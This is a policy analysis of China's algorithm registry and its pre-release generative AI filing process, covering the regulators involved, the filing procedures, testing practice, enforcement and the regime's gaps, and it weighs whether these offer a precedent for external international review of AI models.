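# China's algorithm registry and generative AI filing regime as a precedent for external model review

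## State review of AI models in China and the question of outside inspectors

Companies that offer AI services to the public in China have to report many of them to the state. Since March 2022 they have filed recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what a news feed or shopping app shows next, with a national registry. Since 2023 officials have also tested chatbots and image generators before release. Government review of a model before launch is therefore routine in China, but Beijing's acceptance of inspection by its own officials does not mean it would accept foreign inspectors.

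Whether state review makes outside inspection more likely matters for any international agreement on advanced AI, because governments that cannot examine each other's models have to rely on each other's claims about them. External model review is the evaluation of a model by a body independent of both its developer and the developer's government. The Chinese reviews do not meet this definition because the officials who run them, though independent of the company, work for the state whose conduct an outside inspector would want to check.

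### The regulators and their rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the system with its provincial offices. Its main job is controlling online content. In *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) described the CAC as the clear leader among the agencies that govern AI, but thought its position might weaken once regulation moved beyond content. Legal 500's 2026 overview, *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, still puts the CAC at the centre of AI governance in China, which has no dedicated AI regulator and no general AI law. The industry ministry promotes AI and helps write standards, and the police ministry pursues fraud and deepfake crime.

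Much of the technical detail comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. It wrote the standard for what companies should test in a generative model, and also the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024, which it revised in September 2025. A foreign body looking for a Chinese counterpart would therefore find several candidates, and the one that has handled the most models is a content regulator.

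Three sets of rules support the reviews:

- Recommendation algorithms (2022). The CAC and three other agencies signed these provisions on 31 December 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. They created the algorithm registry.
- Deep synthesis (2022, in force 2023). The term covers the use of AI to generate or alter text, images, audio and video. The agencies signed the rules on 25 November 2022, five days before the release of ChatGPT, and they took effect on 10 January 2023.
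- Generative AI (2023). Seven agencies issued the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) on 10 July, with effect from 15 August.

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) shows in detail how worry about online content led to China's first two sets of rules. The rules on recommendation algorithms followed concern about a news app whose algorithm chose the headlines, and the rules on deep synthesis followed a wave of face-swap videos. The generative AI rules came faster and were softened before they were final. The April 2023 draft required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate", which no chatbot developer could have guaranteed. The final text calls for effective measures to improve accuracy.

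All three sets of rules require filings from services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability", which in practice covers most services open to the public. But Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so a laboratory can train a very capable model and keep it for internal use without having to make a generative AI filing with the CAC.

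### Three procedures that English sources call "registration"

English-language accounts use "registration" for three different things, and official accounts have the same problem. The Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports more than 200 "registered large models", about 30 per cent of the national total, and 147 "registered" AI product applications, although the two groups go through quite different procedures. The Guangzhou municipal government's Chinese-language guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, keeps the procedures separate, so its distinctions are the ones to use.

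Under the 2022 algorithm filing procedure (*suanfa bei'an*), a company reports an algorithm to the CAC's national registry, with a self-assessment of its risks, within ten working days of starting the service. The timing shows that the drafters intended the filing as a notice sent after launch.

Generative AI filing is much stricter. The company submits a security assessment documenting the risks it has looked for and how it handles them, and the application goes through the provincial office to the national CAC. Officials test the model before the public can use it. The procedure has an odd legal basis, because Article 17 of the Interim Measures only requires providers to carry out a security assessment and to file under the 2022 rules. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article published in the newsletter ChinaTalk under the pseudonym Bit Wise, drew on interviews with Chinese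 lawyers in spring 2024 and found that the CAC had built a second, parallel system on that one sentence. One lawyer said that practice had started first and that formal law-making might follow.

Application registration (*dengji*) is a lighter process than generative AI filing. It covers products that use an already filed model, typically through an API (an interface that lets one program use another). For example, the developer of a homework helper that runs on another company's chatbot would register the helper locally, and the model's owner would be responsible for the model's filing.

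One product can need more than one of these procedures. *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at Fangda Partners, gives the example of a service whose search and ranking algorithms go through algorithm filing while its generative component goes through generative AI filing. Lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise two years earlier said instead that a chatbot first went through algorithm filing and the authorities then asked for the harder procedure. The practice may have settled since, or it may still vary by province. Only generative AI filing is of much interest for outside inspectors, because it is the only one of the three in which officials put questions to a model and can delay its release.

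### Grades of outside access

"Access to a model" can mean anything from reading a company's web page to walking through its data centre. Four grades are enough to classify these kinds of access.

Outsiders can read published documents without permission, but in China these documents reveal little. The CAC periodically lists the services that have completed generative AI filing; Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* logged such notices in April, September and November 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 and found published safety results for 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of the 31 had a result published at or before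 launch. The companies may well have tested more in private. Any model that went through generative AI filing certainly had some internal tests, because the company has to submit the results to the regulator.

Black-box testing means testing a model only through its inputs and outputs, for example over an API. The test accounts that Chinese companies open for provincial officials give this kind of access. A tester can show that a model will explain how to break into a power grid, but cannot prove that it never will, because some untried prompt may still produce the answer. The tester also cannot tell whether the version behind the API is the one the developer runs elsewhere.

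Testing with access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can reveal more than testing without them. Whoever holds the weights can run, study and alter the model. A tester can train away its refusals, for example, and then measure what it can do. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so foreign testers need no consent from Beijing to examine one. Some of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, including Kimi K3, which the company Moonshot released in July 2026. For a closed model, the developer would have to hand over the weights, which are the product itself, or let testers work on the developer's own machines.

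In an on-site inspection, inspectors visit the developer's offices and data centres, where they can read training records, question staff and ask about unreleased models. This is the only grade of review that covers the in-house models Article 2 exempts from filing.

Chinese law already gives Chinese officials much of this access. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to explain the sources of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work, and to supply "necessary technical, data, and other supports and assistance". This gives officials far more access than a test account would. Providers owe this duty to "the relevant departments in charge", meaning Chinese ones, and the same article requires everyone who takes part in an inspection to keep state and commercial secrets confidential.

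### Two readings of the Chinese practice

On the more hopeful reading, domestic review makes foreign review easier to introduce. Sheehan argued in 2023 that each new rule added to officials' expertise and that later rules could reuse the registry. He also thought other governments could use such tools for quite different purposes, including democratic oversight. Companies have also learned to write security assessments, keep sets of test questions, let officials try their models and retune them when officials object. The disclosures that Yin and colleagues list for a Chinese filing include risk management, technical documentation, record keeping, human oversight and assessments of robustness and cybersecurity. An international inspector would ask for much the same material. In August 2026 Hogue-Spears argued in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that Beijing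 would need to add little to its existing compliance framework to control models with serious hacking capabilities. (Mythos is an Anthropic model that prompted Washington to start controlling releases.) Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities had begun work on a state-led safety benchmark. Nuclear inspection also offers a precedent. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, concedes that Chinese regulators lack independence but points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in China alongside two Chinese bodies within Party-led ministries.

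The filing regime can also be read as a sign that China would resist outside inspectors, because its reviews serve a political purpose. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires generative services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbids content that harms the nation's image. An official who tests a chatbot against that article is exercising political authority, which governments do not share with foreigners, and a foreign finding that an approved model is dangerous would contradict a decision of the Chinese state. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, sees the same priorities in Chinese diplomacy, which promotes a global framework that emphasises sovereignty and state control. If the domestic system is competent, China can also argue that outsiders have no need to examine a model the CAC has already reviewed. A participant in unofficial US–Chinese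 meetings, writing in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, found that many Chinese experts feel their country has already built a fairly comprehensive governance structure. China's acceptance of nuclear inspections does not refute this view, because China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state that opens civilian sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency voluntarily, and inspectors see the sites it has chosen to list.

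The hopeful reading of the filing regime rests mostly on China's ability to review AI models, and the sceptical one on doubt that it would admit outside inspectors. A government can be able to review models and still refuse to let outsiders do so. China's ability is also uneven, with more experience in testing for politically forbidden answers than for dangerous capabilities. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reported no sign in July 2026 that the government monitored new releases for cyber or biological capabilities, which a foreign inspector would most likely ask about. The experience with political content carries over to those subjects only partly, because the same test accounts and paperwork could be used but the examiners would need different expertise.

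The legal text leaves more room for outside inspectors than the sceptical reading suggests. Article 19 says that inspectors must not leak secrets or "unlawfully provide" them to others, which leaves room for a lawful transfer. Article 6 encourages international cooperation "in an equal and mutually beneficial way" and Chinese participation in writing international rules. Wang herself describes a framework of state-to-state cooperation, which would fit an inspection agreement between governments much better than private auditors or a foreign agency acting on its own authority. The sovereignty argument therefore counts heavily against those auditors and agencies, but much less against inspectors working under an intergovernmental agreement. Better evidence comes from how Chinese authorities responded when particular outsiders sought particular kinds of access.

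### Five questions for every case

Such cases are hard to compare when the word "inspection" covers all of them. Five questions distinguish them, and an agreement could change some of the answers without changing the rest. For example, Chinese officials might continue to do the testing, but for risks that both sides had chosen and with results that both sides could read. The answers below describe generative AI filing as it works today.

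- Who inspects? The CAC and its provincial offices. Some of the lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise said that the agency also hires outside testers, but could not name them.
- With what access? Test accounts and the company's own documents, with the wider powers of Article 19 in reserve.
- For which risks? Forbidden content above all, by the account of every insider in those interviews.
- Who sees the result? The company and the regulator. The public learns which services have passed and never which have not.
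- What follows a failure? Usually another attempt, since a company can adjust its model and go back to the testers as often as it needs to. Skipping the procedure is riskier. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, lists removal from app stores, fines and suspension among the penalties, and in April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide campaign whose targets included services that had never filed.

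## The 2022 algorithm registry

Generative AI filing grew out of an earlier, much less demanding procedure. The CAC opened its online filing system on 1 March 2022, when the provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect. China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022) reported that companies could submit their details there and anyone could look up completed entries.

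### A notice that comes after launch

Article 2 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) covers algorithms that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank items, filter search results or dispatch work. Dispatching includes assigning orders to delivery drivers, so the registry covers more than algorithms that affect what people read.

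Under Article 24, the provider must file within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the provider's name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text the provider proposes to publish. The provider must report any change within ten working days and, if it closes the service, cancel the filing within twenty.

The legal test for who must file is whether a service has public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability. This test comes from an older rule on security assessments, which lists forums, microblogs, chat groups, short video, live streaming and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one such as WeChat), as well as any other service that lets the public voice opinions or could move people to act together. *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, by 王 and 杨, two lawyers at the firm Guantao, advises companies to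 read the rule broadly.

Under Article 25, officials check whether a filing is complete. If it is, they must accept it within thirty working days, issue a number and publish the entry. The article gives missing material as the only ground for refusal. A company that files on the last permitted day and waits the full thirty days could therefore run its algorithm for forty working days, about eight weeks, before it has a number to display.

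Article 27 also requires these providers to carry out a security assessment "according to relevant State regulations", but does not describe its content or tie it to the launch date. Article 28 lets the CAC and other agencies conduct their own assessments, set a deadline for fixing problems, and demand technical help and data. Officials can therefore examine a particular algorithm closely, but a filing does not oblige them to.

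The fines are small, especially for a company the size of Tencent. Officials first warn a company that fails to file and order it to correct the omission. They suspend updates to its service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan only if it refuses or the case is serious. Removal from app stores would hurt far more, and the South China Morning Post named this as a possible result of leaving a deep synthesis algorithm unregistered. Stores have removed apps on a large scale at least once. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, Xie and Zhao (2023), of the law firm Han Kun, describe how a leading store operator removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps on 31 July 2023. Its message to developers cited the deep synthesis rules but also missing operating licences, so the lack of an algorithm filing may not have been the deciding reason.

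### What a company fills in

The CAC published the first thirty entries in August 2022, and they revealed very little. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) gives more detail, drawn from the registry's user manual, which anyone could download from its landing page. The manual's screenshots include parts of the form that never appear in a published entry.

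According to the Guangzhou municipal government, a company can file an algorithm only after it has registered itself and officials have approved its details. It must also prepare four documents: a signed undertaking, an account of how it meets its responsibility for algorithm security, the security self-assessment and the text for publication. The account of responsibility corresponds to Article 7, which requires providers to maintain systems for reviewing how their algorithms work, handling security incidents, protecting data and preventing fraud, among other things.

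The company uploads the self-assessment as a PDF on the page for the algorithm's basic properties. Sheehan and Du could not determine what the assessment must contain. Given the regulation's emphasis on controlling information, they thought it might deal with public expression, but it could also cover the misuse of generative models or adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail).

The next page covers the algorithm's detailed attributes and is the most demanding part of the form shown in the manual. The company has to name every open-source and self-built dataset it used to train the model, give the source of the data, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. The manual gives only the titles of two further sections, "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism". The company also links the algorithm to a product or,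 if it supplies other businesses, describes how it provides the technology.

| Part of the filing | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Names of the company and algorithm, filing number, linked product | Everyone |
| Short description of principle, mechanism, use and purpose | Everyone |
| Names and sources of training datasets | Company and regulator |
| Statement on biometric and other personal data | Company and regulator |
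| Security self-assessment | Company and regulator |
| Strategy and risk-prevention sections | Company and regulator, as far as outsiders can tell |
| The algorithm's code | Company only |

Sheehan and Du found no sign in the manual that the filing requirement would give the Chinese government direct access to companies' algorithms or the underlying code, and other reporting supported them. Some observers had interpreted the requirement that way.

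### From public entry to product

Wanxiang, an online tool that shows users how clothes would look on them, illustrates how much a company tells the public. Its operator publishes the descriptive fields in a notice titled *算法原理及信息处理情况说明*, an explanation of its algorithms and how they handle information. The entry for its image generator runs as follows:

- Principle: software detects the user's face, the outline of the body and its key points in an uploaded photo. A diffusion model, which makes pictures by refining random noise, then combines the photo with existing pictures of fashion models.
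- Mechanism: the system first derives parameters that represent the user's face. It uses them, with the body and clothing data the user has chosen, to generate an image, and finally touches up the face. The operator undertakes to follow the user's authorisation agreement when it handles facial data.
- Use: virtual fitting and outfit suggestions on web pages and in WeChat mini-programs.
- Purpose: to give users a creative tool and make social platforms more entertaining.

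The notice also has a line for the filing number, which Article 26 requires companies to display with a link to the published information.

An engineer could learn the product's general design from this entry, but not whose photographs trained the model, what happens when someone uploads a picture of a child, or how often the safeguards fail. The non-public part of the form should cover the training data, at least by naming the datasets. Another entry in the same notice, for a text generator, lists Alibaba's open-source Tongyi Qianwen as one of the models the product is built on. If testers found a dangerous flaw in a widely used base model, disclosures like this would help them trace the products that depend on it.

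Other companies write less. The social network Weibo described its list of trending searches as the sum of search popularity, discussion popularity and dissemination popularity, multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du remarked that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed this. The formula as they quote it has no term for human editing, although Article 11 requires companies to have mechanisms for manual intervention and to promote mainstream values in trending searches.

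The deep synthesis rules of 2023 extended the same procedure to AI-generated media. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* summarises Article 19, which requires both service providers and "technical supporters" to file. Yicai Global's *China Unveils First List of 41 Registered Deep Synthesis Algorithms* gives examples of each from June 2023. Baidu's text-to-image algorithm was listed under service providers because it served individual users, while the speech-technology company iFlytek listed its large language model Spark under technical supporters because it served businesses.

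One model can appear under both headings. Bit Wise found that Baidu filed its ERNIE model once as a service provider, for the consumer app and website, and again as a technical supporter, for products it sells to companies. The registry therefore counts services, so anyone counting China's distinct models would have to work out which entries share a model.

### Research based on the public lists

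In *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, the research firm Trivium China combined the CAC's separate lists of deep synthesis algorithms and generative AI filings. It counted 3,739 entries as of April 2025, of which 3,234 were deep synthesis algorithms and 505 were generative AI filings. The total excludes ordinary recommendation algorithms and may include a few duplicates.

The entries came from roughly 2,000 companies, after a rough adjustment for subsidiaries. Five places (Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu) accounted for nearly 80 per cent of them. About 22 per cent of entries came from organisations with state ties, broadly defined to include companies with a minority state investor. Thirteen foreign multinationals, including IKEA, Samsung and HP, had filed 19 entries in all. In similar work, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* used a dataset of public-facing models to argue that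 local governments shape clusters of AI companies by using public money to compete with one another.

The lists are much worse at showing which developers matter. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries and DeepSeek had three. Nearly a thousand entries included the words "large model" in Chinese, but Trivium China suspected that most of these were lightly adapted copies of a few well-known models. The published fields don't include a model's size, the computing power used to train it or its test scores. An inspector worried about dangerous capabilities could find company names in the lists but would need other sources to decide which company to visit first.

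The registry had grown to nineteen deep synthesis lists by 30 October 2026, nine of them later than Trivium China's count, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*. If those nine were as long on average as the first ten, the total would now be a little over 6,000 algorithms. That is a rough guess, since the early lists ranged from 41 to 492 algorithms. For generative AI filing, the Cyberspace Administration of China publishes a running total, which stood at 1,245 services on 31 October, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

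### A formality that regulators built on

The filing is a weak way to understand an algorithm. Lawyers and other sources told Bit Wise that filing was relatively easy and largely a formality. Even the nonpublic part consists of the company's own statements, which officials may struggle to judge. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to explain their technology to the CAC using metaphors and simplified language.

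The registry's public entries partly overlap with model cards, the short documents in which some developers describe a model's uses, limits and measured performance. Both describe training data and intended use, but a model card usually also includes performance figures, sometimes broken down by demographic group, that other experts can dispute. The registry's public entries have no such figures, and the government alone decides what counts as a security risk.

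Sheehan nevertheless sees the registry as a tool that regulators can reuse. He and Du did not expect much insight from the first version, but they wrote that officials previously "didn't know what they didn't know" and that the CAC would learn from even a basic record where to demand more. They compared the registry to China's early internet controls, which many outsiders dismissed as futile but the government gradually tightened.

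Events since 2022 mostly support them. Both later sets of rules adopted the filing duty. On 9 November 2026, the CAC shut down the original algorithm filing system and moved everything to a combined one that also takes generative AI and blockchain filings (*关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告*, 2026).

Scholars disagree about how much stricter the procedure became over time. In passages that Bit Wise quotes, Sheehan writes that regulators came to treat the registration of generative models more like a licence, withholding acceptance until the models satisfied them. Angela Huyue Zhang, another scholar of Chinese AI policy, reports lawyers' observations that many companies merely register their security assessments with local offices. If Sheehan is right, regulators have gone well beyond the text of Article 25, which requires officials to accept any complete filing within thirty working days.

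The 2022 filing can be seen as both a formality and a foundation for the generative AI regime. The CAC reused the legal duty to report, the online system and companies' habit of dealing with it, but had to add a method for testing models because the 2022 procedure had none.

The registry is a similarly limited precedent for outside review. It shows that a government can keep a national inventory of thousands of AI services without collecting their code, and publish only some of the information. A foreign or international body could already use the public part to learn which companies offer which services. The unpublished part, especially the dataset names and self-assessments, would be more useful to it, but officials may have checked the companies' claims only for completeness. The body would also need a legal basis for receiving this information, because Article 29 protects companies' commercial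 secrets in much the same terms as Article 19 of the Interim Measures.

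## How a generative AI model is reviewed before release

Chinese officials now normally question a chatbot before its release, and the company waits for permission to launch it. The algorithm registry did not involve such testing, and the text of the Interim Measures did not add it. Article 17, a single sentence, requires only a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and an algorithm filing.

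### How practice went beyond Article 17

The April 2023 draft was closer to what happens today. Its Article 6 required providers to apply to the CAC for a security assessment before they offered a service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). Article 17 of the final text omits "before" and is less clear about who does the assessment. According to the Library of Congress summary, providers still apply to the CAC, but the Chinese verb, *kaizhan*, means "carry out", and Bit Wise translates it that way, which would mean the company assesses itself.

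The draft also referred to a 2018 assessment for new technologies and applications, in which the police took part alongside the CAC. Officials resorted to it in summer 2023, and some lawyers called the resulting process "security assessment 2.0". After the final rules came out, the CAC alone handled enforcement. Bit Wise found only one small official hint that the CAC was running a second filing: the results for generative models appeared through provincial offices and on a separate CAC list rather than on the algorithm registry's website.

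By 2026 lawyers were describing the split as settled. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *China Law and Practice*, derive the two filings from two different regulations. They trace the whole regime to a 2025 amendment of the Cybersecurity Law, which requires the state, in very general terms, to strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision of AI. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, compared the Chinese and British registers and still found no explicit legal basis for the consultations and tests that officials conduct outside the online system. A general AI law might provide one. In July 2026 the state planning commission called for faster work on such a law, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly digest of AI regulation.

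### One chatbot's route through the offices

Suppose a company in Guangzhou has trained its own model and wants to offer a chatbot to the public. The Guangzhou municipal government sets out the official steps in its guide. Details missing from the guide come mostly from Chinese lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed between April and June 2024, so some of that detail is more than two years old.

The company usually completes the algorithm filing first, which is the easy part. It then reports to the provincial office of the CAC and receives a form for the generative AI filing. The form asks about the product's functions, the training data, how the algorithm works and how the company reviews content. With it go several documents:

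- the security self-assessment report;
- the service agreement and privacy policy;
- the rules that workers followed when they labelled training data;
- the list of keywords that the product blocks;
- the set of questions that the company used to test the model.

TC260's test standard, available in English in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), took effect as a national standard on 1 November 2025. Pi and colleagues describe it as the benchmark companies must meet in practice, although the Interim Measures impose the obligation to file.

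Following the guide, the company also opens two kinds of test accounts for the officials, one with the chatbot's additional content-review layer and one without it. With both, officials can tell whether a refusal comes from the model's training or from a separate filter that caught a word in the question, which an ordinary user cannot do. The difference matters for safety because anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the company's filter. The guide does not cover how officials use the two accounts or how many questions they ask.

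The provincial office reads the documents and tests the model. If it is dissatisfied, it tells the company what to change, and the company revises its paperwork or adjusts the model and resubmits. The lawyers described several rounds of fine-tuning (further training on examples of the answers the company wants). When the province is satisfied, it forwards the case to the national CAC, which rereads the documents and conducts its own technical review. A model that passes receives a filing number, and one that fails at this level must go through the filing again.

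Filing in Beijing takes two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), a brief report on a city press conference. The city's internet office had introduced one-on-one guidance for applicants. The average presumably covers only companies that finished, and Beijing's office has had more practice than any other. The guidance also raises a question about independence, because the office that provides it belongs to the same system that decides whether the model is fit for release.

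### Where the accounts conflict

The lawyers disagreed about who starts the process. Some said that companies apply on their own initiative, others that the CAC requests the generative AI filing after seeing the algorithm filing. Under Guangzhou's guide, the company starts the process. The lawyers also disagreed about whether provincial offices run their own tests or only pass documents to Beijing. Bit Wise suspected that practice varied by province. According to the guide, both levels run tests, but that settles the question only for Guangdong.

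It is also unclear who asks the questions. Some lawyers believed the CAC was using outside contractors, but the guide does not mention them. If the contractors exist, a foreign body that wanted to compare methods with its Chinese counterparts would not know whose methods to ask about.

Official documents differ on who handles application registration. Under Guangzhou's guide, registration goes through the same steps as the full filing, up to the national Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and is exempt only from the security assessment report. The CAC's notice of 20 November 2026 assigns registration to local offices. The notice is probably the better guide to current practice, since the CAC runs the system.

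### Growth, and changes since 2024

The totals have grown quickly:

| Date | Generative AI filings | Application registrations |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | no figure |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Bit Wise reported the CAC's August 2024 figure. The figures for the end of 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the figures for the end of 2024 come from subtracting the 2025 additions. Digital Policy Alert logged the February totals, and the October totals are in the CAC's November notice.

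Companies completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Some of the growth may be due to subsidies that several local governments tie to successful registration. Pi and colleagues cite an offer in Shenzhen of up to one million yuan per registered algorithm.

In September and October 2026, 133 services completed the filing, or about two a day. If officials followed Guangzhou's steps, each model went through two technical reviews, one provincial and one national, and some went through more. Testers seem unlikely to be able to examine models deeply at that pace unless there are a great many of them. Pi and colleagues also doubt that the authorities can fully verify what companies submit.

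In 2024, one lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering requiring the full procedure only for riskier models. That August, the agency's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize the filing process for large models" and reduce companies' costs. Progress towards sorting models by risk has been slow. On 15 July 2026, TC260 issued a draft method for classifying AI applications by security level (summarised in Mok, 2026, *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*). The draft covers applications and may never be used to decide which models officials test.

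Application registration has done more to relieve the pressure. At the end of 2024 there was about one registration for every three filings. In September and October 2026 there were 224 new registrations and 133 new filings. A growing share of the companies that offer AI products to the Chinese public therefore rely on the testing of another company's model and never submit their own.

The full filing now also covers new kinds of product. Merits & Tree recorded seven filings in July 2026 for generative services that run on the phone itself, and Yicai's *网信中国：3款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* (2026) reported three more in September, including one called YOYO Claw. Services that imitate a human companion now have their own rules. For example, Yin and colleagues write that a companion service with a million registered users must undergo a security assessment by the CAC.

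### Why no one can calculate a failure rate

The CAC does not publish the number of applications, so the approval rate cannot be calculated from the 1,245 figure. Even a complete list of applications would not give a clear rate, because companies can keep trying. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it is not really possible to fail. Some companies may keep trying for a long time, and others presumably give up, but the published record would look the same in both cases.

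The closest available figure to a pass rate comes from the Chinese technology outlet 36kr, which estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models and that about 45 per cent of them had completed the filing. The other 55 per cent had not necessarily failed. Academic institutes had built 60 of the 305 models and may never have meant to put them online. If none of those 60 had filed, about 56 per cent of the remaining models would have completed the filing. The rest would still include models from companies that were waiting for a decision and from companies that had never applied.

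Outsiders cannot tell from a list of approved models whether the review is a serious safety check, but a failure rate would help. It would be a serious check if officials sent back half of all models for giving dangerous instructions, but not if they sent back nearly all of them once over a few political questions.

### A licence or a registration?

Chinese law has a long tradition of *bei'an*, the filing of basic facts for the record. Sheehan mentions filings for construction projects, published books and the colour of a car. These systems are explicitly not licences, though he adds that the line has blurred for algorithms. He calls the generative AI procedure a licence because officials withhold acceptance, a practice that began in informal exchanges with the companies. Zhang takes the contrary view because lawyers told her in December 2023 that many companies by then only registered with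 local offices and no longer needed a licence before launch.

For a company with its own model and a public chatbot, the procedure fits Sheehan's description much better. Officials examine the model before release, judge how it behaves as well as whether the forms are complete, and can withhold the filing number. The procedure is therefore a form of licensing, even though officials have approved many models.

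Zhang's description fits a product built on someone else's filed model, because the product's developer deals with a local office and submits no security assessment report. The match is imperfect, since her lawyers spoke of companies registering those assessments. They may have been describing an early stage of the system, before the lighter procedure took its present form. Her wider point, that Beijing had eased the process to help the industry, is compatible with a licence still being required, and it agrees with Zhuang's promise of lower costs and Beijing's coaching of applicants.

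"Approval" is the right word for the full generative AI filing. Pi and colleagues side with Sheehan and call the Chinese system "pre-market approval", but they apply the term to all three procedures, which is too broad. The 2022 rules let a company file an algorithm after launch, and the paper's own comparison describes the review of those filings as a procedural check.

The review is an approval process that lacks some of the usual safeguards for applicants. Guangzhou's guide gives no deadline for either office's decision and mentions no appeal. A company that disagrees with the testers can argue with them, retrain its model or wait. This gives officials a great deal of leverage, which they could use to demand tests for other dangers without a new law. The process also leaves little written reasoning for outsiders to examine.

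### Enforcement against unfiled services

Officials mostly catch missing filings through app stores and product pages. The CAC requires live products to prominently display the name and the filing or registration number of the model they use. Pi and colleagues report that some app stores require an algorithm filing number for new apps. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that the stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo have begun rechecking apps they already carry.

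Local offices also pursue individual companies. In March 2026 the internet regulator in Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, summoned a company that had neither registered its AI application nor carried out the required safety evaluations, according to MLex's *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens* (2026).

The national campaign that began in April 2026 produced much larger numbers, but it is unknown how many of the services involved had skipped the filing. Merits & Tree counted more than 14,000 AI products that had broken the rules in the first phase. In September Xinhua gave totals of more than 2,400 websites and apps and 5.61 million pieces of content. The two counts probably cover different phases or categories. Xinhua listed the campaign's targets as false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors, and its examples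 of punished services also concerned content.

Yin and colleagues advise clients that the CAC may take down an unfiled service, especially if it has many users or generates illegal content. To show how serious the consequences can be, they cite Alien Chat, a companion app whose founder faces criminal prosecution. The charge concerns pornographic output, so the case is weak evidence about the risk of not filing. An unfiled service with few users and inoffensive answers could probably operate for some time, even if its model had dangerous capabilities.

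### What escapes the review

Several important kinds of model never undergo this testing. The largest gap is the Article 2 exemption for research and internal use, which the drafters deliberately added after the April 2023 draft. In *平衡与发展*, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) of the law firm Han Kun welcomed the change, writing that it greatly reduced the burden on companies still developing models and reassured businesses that wanted to use generative AI internally.

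It is less certain whether products for business customers must go through review. The Interim Measures define providers to include companies that offer their model through an API, so selling access to a model does not automatically exempt a company. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials interpret "public" broadly and had sometimes included products meant only for companies. Still, business products face much lower hurdles, and Bit Wise wrote that some developers might focus on them for that reason, or launch abroad first while they waited for a decision at home.

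Open weights also appear to fall outside the filing requirement. Article 2 of the Interim Measures does not seem to apply to a developer that publishes a model's weights for download but runs no service for the mainland public. This is an inference from the wording, and the CAC could take a broader view of what counts as a service. A company that later builds a public chatbot on those weights would have to file, but by then people around the world may have copied the model, and officials cannot recall it. In practice, many developers of open-weight models also run a public chatbot in China, so officials do see a version of their models, though not necessarily before the weights are released.

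It is harder to tell how updated models are reviewed. Article 17 requires providers to file modifications, yet the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reported a change to only one service's filing information in September and October 2026, when its list included more than a thousand services. AI companies alter their models far more often than that. Officials may retest some new versions privately, since Bit Wise found signs that the CAC stays in contact with companies after launch. If they do not, many filing numbers now belong to models that differ from the ones that were tested.

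### What the regulator can see, and who can check it

When a model goes through the filing, Chinese officials see the company's description of its training data, its test questions and results, its list of blocked words, and the model's behaviour with and without the outer filter. The guide does not require the company to hand over the weights. Unless officials use their wider inspection powers, they rely on the company to describe honestly how it trained the model, and on their own questions for everything else.

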